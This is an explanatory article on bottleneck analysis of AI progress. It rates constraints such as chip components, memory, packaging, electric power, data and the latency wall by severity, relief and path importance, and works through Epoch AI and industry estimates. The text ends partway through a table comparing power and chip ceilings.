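# Bottleneck analysis of AI progress: rating constraints by severity, relief and importance for the path to advanced systems

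## The inputs to AI progress and the four things analysts rate

Bottleneck analysis of AI progress is the study of what holds back the development of more advanced artificial intelligence. It covers shortages, such as too few chips or too little electric power, and abilities that current systems lack, such as retaining what they learn from experience. For each constraint, analysts try to determine how severely it limits progress, how far anyone has eased it or could ease it, and how much difference easing it further would make to progress.

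### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin building one by collecting and cleaning data, much of it text from the internet. The model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with human feedback and partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as working code. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation, and takes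 more when the model produces a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers.

The demand for inputs changes as the balance between the stages shifts. The safety report, whose evidence ends in late 2025, described post-training as needing only moderate computation but a great deal of human labour. A few months later *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), stated that the later stages of training had begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or more.

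| Input | What it contributes | What it needs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic that adjusts the weights, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) | Chips, power, time |
| Algorithms | Better results from the same compute | Researchers, compute for experiments |
| Data | The examples and problems a model learns from | Human writing and labelling; increasingly, compute that generates new data |
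| Chips | The speed of the computation | Factories, memory, power |
| Electric power | Energy to run and cool the chips | Power plants, grid connections |
| Research labour | New algorithms, better data, training runs that work | People, compute for experiments and, more and more, AI systems |

The physical inputs form a chain, and simple arithmetic links them:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

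Analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip as a standard unit of computing capacity. Each H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a training run using 100,000 of them at 40% of peak for 60 days would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. The power needed depends on the number of chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 110 megawatts.

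Making good use of compute also requires enough data. Genewein and colleagues point to the language model Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained on too little data. The safety report estimates that in recent years training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and datasets 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year.

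Research labour is harder to place in the chain because it sits in a loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws the inputs as a graph in which researchers, experiments and AI systems together produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, with training compute and data, produce more capable systems, which help with the next round of research and bring in money for more chips and data. By one estimate cited in the paper, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. Even allowing for the difference between one company and a whole industry, this fits poorly with Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, which gives training, experiments and inference roughly equal shares of AI power demand. Companies publish little about this split, and Cunningham and colleagues count the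 division of research spending among the biggest unknowns.

Much of the literature puts compute at the centre. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, argues that algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers put more compute to use. The most effective algorithms have been general methods that exploit computation, and developers can now use compute to generate training data. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They note that brute-force search fails in virtually all realistic domains however much compute it gets, and that the gains come from searching more efficiently. Epoch AI concedes that the role of compute is a key uncertainty, and that AI abilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the limit.

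### Severity, relief, path importance and maturity

People discussing a constraint tend to confuse four of its properties. A restaurant with one oven illustrates the differences. On a winter Friday, sixty guests want a roast, but the oven can cook only thirty. The cooks could prepare forty-five if they had the oven space.

*Severity* is how much a constraint reduces or delays the result. The oven reduces the restaurant's output by fifteen dinners a night, from the forty-five the cooks could make to thirty.

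*Relief* is how far someone has eased or could ease a constraint, either by expanding supply or by needing less of the input. The owner can order a second oven, or she can cook some of the meat overnight and need less oven time on Friday. If overnight cooking yields ten more dinners, it makes up two thirds of the loss.

*Path importance* is how much the date or level of the target would change if the constraint eased. Suppose the owner wants to double her income by next year. The oven matters a great deal if she expects to get there by selling roasts. If she expects to get there with a lunchtime salad counter, more ovens would not help, although the Friday shortage is just as severe. The *main path* is the route by which an analyst expects to reach the target, and two analysts who disagree about it will rate the same constraint's path importance differently.

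*Maturity* is how developed and proven a technology or ability is, regardless of its effect on the target. Ovens are a very mature technology, yet an oven is what limits the roasts. A robot that plates desserts may barely work, but perfecting it would not increase the number of dinners produced.

Genewein and colleagues make several of these distinctions under other names. They grade severity by calling a bottleneck a friction if it slows progress and a blocker if it halts progress for years. For relief, they list what could counter each bottleneck. They also treat a bottleneck's importance as dependent on the route to advanced systems. The cost of training runs, for example, may become a major bottleneck if progress comes only from ever larger runs, but may be a marginal friction if progress comes from better algorithms or from AI systems that improve themselves.

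### A target, an actor and a period

A bottleneck is a constraint that holds back a stated actor's progress toward a stated target over a stated period. The term is meaningless without all three. For example, an oven is not a bottleneck for a restaurant that serves only salads.

Whether electric power is a bottleneck for AI depends on the developer and the time frame. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* relates a company's spending on compute to what it has to wait for. Below $30 million, the company rents chips with almost no wait. Up to $1 billion, it buys them and waits about half a year. At $3 billion, it has to build a data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10 billion to $30 billion it needs a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years. That last wait can determine what the biggest developer trains next year,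 but it matters much less for the same developer's plans for 2035 and does not affect a university group that rents its chips.

How much chips limit progress also depends on the actor. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A leading company can therefore grow faster than the world's stock for a while by taking a larger share of new chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that starts with a 20% share and grows at that pace reaches about 80% within five years, and from then on the supply of chips limits the leading companies much as it limits the industry. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of findings, showed a similar pattern, with Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold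 a year and OpenAI's threefold, against about 2.5-fold for the computing power of newly sold chips.

The choice of target makes the largest difference. Three targets recur in the literature.

The simplest is a training run of a given size. In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. They examined power, chips, data and the "latency wall", a speed limit set by unavoidable delays inside the computation, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible. Their estimate doesn't cover what a model trained with that much compute could do.

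The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a different kind of target, AI that can automate most cognitive labour, which it calls by the industry's shorthand, AGI (artificial general intelligence). For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (October 2025), AISI researchers interviewed experts about what stood in the way, and the barriers they list are things that AI systems do badly. Nobody knows how many FLOP this target requires. Epoch AI says that compute scaling cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive, and AISI is unsure how much of the remaining progress depends on new research and how much on more compute.

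Cunningham and colleagues study *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A growing supply of chips, which Sevilla and colleagues set out to forecast, therefore counts as success only if AI's own output pays for it.

Reaching one of these targets does not guarantee reaching the others. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could produce a model that still cannot do most cognitive work. Even if AI took over all AI research, progress might not accelerate, because new ideas may become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an acceleration confined to the abilities that improve algorithms, which would leave the wider economy mostly unchanged.

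### Shortages, missing abilities and slow adoption

A shortage of chips, power or data is a supply constraint. The supply can be measured, usually has a price, and often has a lead time, the wait between ordering something and being able to use it. An analyst can compare the existing supply with what the target requires, but can't do the same for a missing ability. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its developers have trained and released it. Continual learning has no known lead time. It might be achieved with models that handle more information at once, or with methods that adjust the weights during use with little compute, or it might require an idea that nobody has had yet.

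Shortages and missing abilities are not always easy to tell apart. AISI notes that AI systems lag on work whose quality is hard to check, such as strategic decisions with consequences years away, and part of the reason is that researchers cannot easily turn such work into a training signal. An analyst could call this a missing ability or a shortage of a certain kind of data, and the choice affects where they look for relief. Genewein and colleagues include both kinds in a single list of seven bottlenecks, which ranges from a lack of data to the possibility that today's type of neural network cannot reach AGI. The list also includes deliberate slowdown through regulation or public backlash, which is neither a shortage nor a missing ability.

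Limits on adoption hold back the use of systems that already work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish when AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people from when it replaces them, since regulation or slow diffusion may keep people in their jobs. In medicine, according to the safety report, systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. If the target is what AI can do, this delay is not directly a bottleneck, but it can become one by reducing revenue. Revenue helps justify spending on chips, and companies whose investments earn too little may sharply cut the spending behind the growth in compute.

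Analysts make such analyses with different decisions in mind. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, has forecast the power demand of frontier training through 2030, which matters to utilities because they must plan plants and lines years ahead. Epoch AI draws on the International Energy Agency for comparisons with other uses of electricity. Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models, commissioned *AI in 2030*. AISI offers its indicators to people in AI safety and national security who need warning of new abilities. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, want AI companies to publish the measurements that would show whether an acceleration has begun.

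## Finding the constraint that binds: the parts of an AI chip

An AI chip has three main parts. Logic dies, small rectangles of silicon cut from a disc called a wafer, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside the logic dies, supplies them with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other firms design, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic and does nearly all of this packaging, which it calls CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

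### The fixed-proportions formula

A chip without memory is as useless as one without logic, so the scarcest part determines how many chips the industry can finish. If there is enough logic for *a* chips, enough packaging for *b* and enough memory for *c*, then

output = min(*a*, *b*, *c*)

Economists call this a fixed-proportions formula because every chip needs a fixed amount of each input, and more of one cannot make up for less of another. The input that allows the fewest chips is the *binding constraint*, and only increasing its supply raises output.

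Suppose that logic allows 10 million chips a year, packaging 6 million and memory 5 million.

| Change | Logic allows | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 6 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Double packaging | 10 million | 12 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Double memory | 10 million | 6 million | 10 million | 6 million |
| Double both | 10 million | 12 million | 10 million | 10 million |

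Doubling the memory supply raises output by only 20%, or 1 million chips, because packaging then binds. Doubling packaging alone adds nothing, but doubling both doubles output. An analyst therefore needs to know both which input binds and how much slack the others have, because that slack limits the gain from relieving one shortage alone.

The formula describes one chip design at a time. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its newer B300 has 288, so the memory for one million B300s would be enough for 3.6 million H100s. A designer can ease a memory shortage by putting less memory in each chip, usually with some loss of performance. Economists have other formulas for inputs that can partly replace each other.

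### Signs of a binding constraint

Outsiders cannot observe *a*, *b* and *c* directly, so they look at prices, sold-out orders, idle equipment elsewhere in the supply chain and the share of supply that AI chip designers consume.

A high share of supply suggests that designers have little left to buy. The binding input should also become expensive, because one more unit makes a whole extra chip possible and a designer would pay up to the profit on that chip for it, whereas an extra unit of any other input is worth nothing to them. But a supplier can also ration its output without raising prices much. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC told investors that its pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic", so a shortage of its wafers might barely show in the price.

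Reports that a part is sold out are more direct evidence, but they usually come from the seller, and buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need. Idle complementary equipment is the strongest evidence. If packaging lines sit idle while memory makers turn customers away, memory is limiting output. Companies seldom publish this information.

### How Epoch AI estimated component use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset on the first of these signs. The dataset estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, packaging and HBM went to the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

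Epoch AI starts from the number of chips each company sold, which it infers largely from revenue. It then dates the components earlier than the sale, because a chip sold in spring may contain memory attached in winter. It assumes that TSMC finishes the logic ten weeks before the sale and that packaging, when the memory is attached, happens about eight weeks before. It also adds unsold chips, including about 700,000 Nvidia H200s in stock at the end of 2025 and a similar number of H20s left unsold because of US export restrictions.

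Next, it converts chips into components. For logic, the calculation is

wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

If a wafer holds enough dies for 30 chips, and 70% of the dies and 95% of the packages work, it yields about 20 chips, so a million chips take about 50,000 wafers. These numbers are illustrative. Epoch AI uses separate figures for each type of chip.

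The last step compares this use with supply. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, the two manufacturing generations that AI chips used, by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC took in about $8 billion for 3-nanometre wafers at roughly $20,000 each, which implies about 400,000 wafers. Including other manufacturers, the world total was about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. It measures HBM supply by market value, which was about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

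Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range of plausible values and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the margin of uncertainty. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of packaging in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, but the gap was wider for Google in 2025, at 96,000 for JP Morgan and 81,000 for Epoch AI.

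Epoch AI estimates that the four designers consumed over 90% of packaging capacity and of HBM by value in 2025 as a whole, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Its separate quarterly dataset gives about 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic for the same year.

The two estimates cover different periods. The whole-year estimate assumes a 16-week lag for logic, so it compares chips from 2025 with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. The quarterly dataset covers calendar 2025, and its total is higher, at 3.8 million wafers, because supply was growing. Twelve per cent of the smaller total is about 400,000 wafers, or 10.5% of the larger one, so the choice of period explains nearly all of the difference for logic. For HBM, using the earlier period lowers total supply from $35 billion to $31.6 billion. The two estimates also treat unfinished chips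 differently. These differences are all small compared with the gap between AI chips' share of logic, roughly a tenth, and their share of the other parts, roughly nine tenths.

### From packaging to memory

The quarterly figures show one constraint easing while another tightened.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of packaging | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
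| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| July–September 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In late 2024, packaging lines had almost no spare capacity. TSMC expanded them from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. This is a clear case of relieving a constraint by building more. The four designers took up much of the new capacity but not all of it, as one would expect if something else had begun to limit them. Epoch AI also cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S, an older version of the process, built up in mid-2025, while supply of the newer version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips stayed tight.

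The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened for two reasons. First, newer chips hold much more of it, and Nvidia's HBM consumption nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market only doubled. Second, Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before US export controls cut off their access. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December.

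The departure of Chinese buyers makes the second column of the table harder to interpret. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, the four designers' share of HBM rose by 21 percentage points, but their spending on it rose only from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. The whole market shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion. If the market had not shrunk, their share would have reached about 74% instead of 85%. The export controls freed up supply for US designers, even though their rising share looks like a sign of growing shortage.

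Epoch AI cautions that quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones, and the highest number in each column of the table is among the least reliable. In early 2025, estimated use of packaging was so close to estimated supply that use exceeded supply in many of the simulation's runs. The 97% figure for HBM in late 2025 depends heavily on how much HBM Nvidia had in stock. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Nvidia's AI-related raw materials were HBM and that Nvidia acquired 70% of that HBM in the last quarter. Under its median assumptions, this comes to about $1 billion, or 9 of the 97 percentage points. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia stockpiled HBM partly because HBM was scarce, so the 97% is not fully independent evidence of a shortage.

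### What a high share proves

A more basic problem with inferring a shortage from these shares is that HBM and CoWoS are used almost entirely for AI chips. AI chip designers would buy nearly all HBM even in a glut, just as airlines buy nearly all jet fuel whether or not it is scarce.

Another difficulty is that Epoch AI measures HBM supply by sales, so the 97% figure shows who bought the memory but not whether the factories could have made more. The packaging figure is better evidence because it compares use with capacity. At 98%, the packaging lines were nearly full. At 84%, they may have had some room, although the remaining 16% could also include use by designers that Epoch AI does not track.

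Logic has the opposite problem, because a factory can run at full capacity while AI chips account for a tenth of its output. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same wafers, and Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. Epoch AI says all three inputs have been tight since 2023.

Epoch AI replies that logic was a softer constraint, because AI designers could outbid other buyers without waiting for new factories. Its figures support this. To double their share of logic from 10% to 20%, AI designers would have needed other customers to give up one in nine of their wafers. By contrast, other customers had only 3% of HBM left to give up in late 2025. AI designers could also afford to pay more for logic. Epoch AI estimates that it makes up about 13% of the component cost of their chips, so even a doubling of wafer prices would have raised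 that cost by only about 13%.

The 10% figure could be too low. TSMC said that AI accelerators, its term for AI chips, brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or about $21–23 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of what the four designers spent on logic and packaging add up to $15.3 billion. Other designers' chips explain part of the difference, but even if the whole difference were advanced logic wafers, AI's share of logic would be about a fifth.

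A chip designer with more money than its rivals may still have to wait for wafers, however. TSMC does not auction its wafers, and it told investors in January 2026 that it now plans with customers at least two to three years ahead.

The other evidence for 2025 favours Epoch AI's conclusion. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. Customers have little reason to finance a supplier's factory if they can get enough by paying more for existing output.

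### The memory shortage in 2026

During 2026, the shortage spread well beyond AI chips. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and manufacturers can move production between HBM and other DRAM. ITdaily's *Memory shortage to make smartphones and PCs more expensive until 2027* reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were shifting capacity from consumer memory to HBM and memory for data-centre servers.

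Supply agreements and firm AI orders account for about half of available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the storage memory in phones and laptops, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Gangwar (2026) reported in December in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. With that much capacity committed, IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and PC shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027. It expects the average price of a phone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. The steepest drop would be in phones priced below $200, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

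These numbers weaken the contrast between memory and logic. AI designers already buy nearly all HBM, but their orders can still lead DRAM factories to shift production away from memory for phones, and much of the extra memory for AI is coming from this shift. HBM supply is therefore less limited over a year or two than AI designers' 97% share of purchases implies. In any given quarter, the limit depends more on how fast manufacturers can convert their production lines.

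Manufacturers have also been cautious about adding capacity. IDC (2026) named demand from AI infrastructure as the main cause of the shortage, but also said the large producers were deliberately holding back, putting profit ahead of volume. SK Hynix's accounts are consistent with this. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%. The company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 but less than half of its third-quarter profit.

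Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by about two years. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028 and thinks new capacity will go to AI and servers first. In July, Roach (2026) reported in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* that the company's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year. The company says the shortage could last through 2030. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) adds that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could ship. SK Hynix has an interest in such statements, since buyers who fear a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts. It already has contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Investors were less confident, and in late October its shares stood about 50% below their mid-year peak amid fears that AI spending would slow.

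### Logic tightens

Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips will use. TSMC's actions in 2026 suggest this was happening. In January, it told investors that cloud companies, which buy chips from TSMC's customers, were asking it directly for capacity. In April, TrendForce (2026) reported that TSMC would expand 3-nanometre production, although it normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned capacity. By July, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC was adding three 3-nanometre factories and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. It had also raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

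None of this had ended the shortage by autumn. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC's two most advanced logic processes and its packaging were all in short supply in September. A month later TSMC told investors that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). The chairman, C.C. Wei, was less definite on the same call. He said that the gap between supply and demand remained large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

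AI chip production seems to have grown mostly by using new wafer output, although Epoch AI's argument implies that AI designers could also take wafers from phone makers. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 21%. But TSMC's total revenue grew so much that its smartphone revenue still rose slightly, from an average of about $8.8 billion a quarter in 2025 to about $9.8 billion. This comparison is rough because phone orders vary with the season and wafer prices may have changed.

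The shortages also affect each other. The bottom layer of an HBM stack is itself a logic die, and some are now made on the 3-nanometre process, so making more HBM takes more logic capacity. But a memory shortage that cuts phone production should reduce demand for phone processors and free some wafers for AI chips. The simple formula treats *a*, *b* and *c* as independent, but this is no longer quite true.

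Packaging, memory and logic are all tight, so we can't tell from shares of supply which one binds in late 2026, but we could tell from inventories. If finished logic dies were piling up for lack of memory, memory would be the limit. If memory were piling up, the limit would be logic or packaging, unless the buyer was hoarding. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $8.8 billion of unfinished products, but not how many of them already contained memory. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% did.

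New factories will provide another test of what limits the supply of AI chips. TSMC now plans to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at another factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. If shipments of AI chips jump soon after these factories open, with no comparable increase in memory, logic was probably the limit. If wafers accumulate instead, the limit was probably memory or packaging.

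Finished chips need a data centre with electricity, so the same formula applies to the whole system, with chips as one input and power as another. In October, TSMC said that demand for its chips exceeded supply even after accounting for customers' finances, data-centre construction and available power, and that it had sent its own teams to the United States to check. Its estimate suggests that chips were then the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, although power could be the tighter limit for a single developer waiting years for power equipment.

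## Severity as a ceiling on training runs

The fixed-proportions formula works for a whole training run as well as for a chip. For each constraint, an analyst estimates the largest training run it would allow by a given date. The lowest of these ceilings is the largest feasible run:

largest feasible run = min(power ceiling, chip ceiling, data ceiling, latency ceiling)

Analysts can compare constraints measured in different units by converting each to FLOP. Given ten gigawatts of power and a quadrillion words of text, for example, they can work out how large a training run each would support.

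A ceiling also makes severity measurable. Suppose a developer would train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 if it faced no constraints, but its power supply allows only 5 × 10²⁸. Power then cuts the run to a quarter of its size. If the ceiling doubles every year, the developer reaches 2 × 10²⁹ two years late, and if it quadruples every year, one year late. If the power ceiling were 10³⁰ instead, the severity of the power constraint would be zero, and the developer would have enough power for a run five times as large as the one it wanted.

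### Four ceilings for 2030

The founding example of this method is the August 2024 report by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. The largest training runs at the time had used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years of fourfold annual growth would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹. The report estimates a ceiling for each of four constraints as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the true ceiling is below the interval and a 10% chance that it is above.

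| Constraint | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, sites across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Current network designs, nine months at most | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

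Epoch AI's overall estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, matches the trend. A run of that size would be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which was 10,000 times larger than GPT-2's. Power would probably limit training runs first, followed by chips. The ceiling set by data is the most uncertain, and latency would limit only much larger runs.

The range for power across the US comes from subtracting ordinary uses, such as websites and cloud storage, from projected data centre capacity. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and with 15% growth a year they would have about 90 by 2030. Ordinary uses would take about 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied developer might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 gigawatts. Because ordinary uses take most of the capacity, a small change in the growth rate greatly changes what is left for AI. At 10% growth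 only about 11 gigawatts would remain, and at 20% nearly 60.

To draw on power in several regions, a developer has to split a training run across distant data centres, which exchange updates to the model's weights many times an hour. The volume of data limits such a run more than the distance does. Signals for one exchange need only 0.11 seconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, but with a single 2024 network switch at each site, a run could reach only about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected links roughly 80 to 400 times faster by 2030, which would allow 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, so power would usually limit a run before network capacity did.

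The chip estimate assumes that production grows by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and memory, that chips get 44% faster each year, and that one developer can use between 10% and 40% of the supply. The median result is 100 million H100-equivalents in a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months. If TSMC devoted all its advanced wafers to AI chips, and nothing else ran short, the ceiling would rise about tenfold.

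The data ceiling is so uncertain because errors in the data estimate get squared. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's weights. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. The researchers who trained Chinchilla found that a model should have about 20 training tokens per weight, so twice as much data calls for a model twice as large, and training it takes four times the compute:

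training compute = 6 × tokens × (tokens ÷ 20) = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, which would support a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could add a great deal, but nobody knows how many tokens of text a second of video is worth. Estimates of the available data therefore span a fiftyfold range in tokens, which becomes a range of a few thousandfold in FLOP. They leave out data that AI systems generate, which might remove the limit altogether.

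### How much power a run on trend would need

The ceilings describe supply. For power, Epoch AI also estimated demand, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in 2024.

1. Meta trained the model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The whole cluster needed 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger.
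3. Chips had been getting 28% more energy-efficient each year, which makes a factor of about 4 by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones gives another factor of 2. Runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which gives a factor of 3. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24.
4. The run would therefore need 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B. That is 5.6 gigawatts before rounding, and Epoch AI's figure is 6.

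This is a little less than the 8 gigawatts the best-supplied developer could expect to have, so on these central estimates there would be just enough power for a training run that follows the trend.

Run length is the weakest of these factors. Better chips and 8-bit arithmetic reduce the energy a run needs, but a longer run only spreads the same energy over more days. Tripling Llama's 72 days would take about seven months. Developers have reason to avoid such long runs because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Epoch AI has since calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, which puts seven months just within the limit. But *AI in 2030*, also from Epoch AI, cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months.

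If runs stay at 72 days, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. The assumed run length also affects the ceilings. By Epoch AI's calculation, a 5-gigawatt campus could complete a run that size in just over 300 days, but in 100 days it could complete only about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### The latency wall

Adding chips stops speeding up training at some point, because some steps have to wait for others. A model consists of layers, and data has to pass through them in order. The training program feeds in a batch of tokens, passes it forward through every layer to get the model's predictions, then passes the errors back through every layer to work out how to change the weights. Only after updating the weights can it start on the next batch. So however many chips a developer has,

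shortest possible training time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

For each batch, a layer performs four large matrix multiplications in sequence in the forward pass and four more in the backward pass. On a server with eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including 4.5 to start the calculation and 9.2 to exchange results between chips. All eight multiplications therefore take at least about 110 microseconds.

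The time spent on each layer adds up over a training run and limits the run's size. Epoch AI considered a model with 700 trillion weights, which would have roughly 900 layers. At 120 microseconds per layer, one batch takes about a tenth of a second. The model would need 14 quadrillion tokens of training data, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens, which would take nine months. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a larger one could not finish in that time.

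The real limit is probably lower, because a model of this size would need to split each multiplication across chips in many servers. Signals between servers raise the delay per layer to about 400 microseconds, which lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change, and averaging over more examples makes the estimate less noisy. Once the noise is small, more examples improve the estimate little. The batch size at which this happens is the *critical batch size*. Beyond it, doubling the batch doubles the compute per step but barely reduces the number of steps.

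Nobody knows what the critical batch size will be for much larger models. The figure of 60 million tokens comes from speculation about GPT-4. If the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of weights, as Epoch AI tentatively assumed, the ceiling lies between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. The low end is 15 times the overall estimate for 2030. Developers could raise the ceiling with more direct connections between servers, more chips per server or models with fewer layers.

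### How firm the ranking is

The ranges for power and chips overlap so much that we can be only moderately confident in ranking power first and chips second. We can estimate that confidence by treating the range for power across the US and the range for chips as the central 80% intervals of two independent lognormal distributions.

| | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval, base-10 logarithm | 28.3 to 30.3 | 29.0 to 30.7 |
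| Mean | 29.30 | 29.85 |
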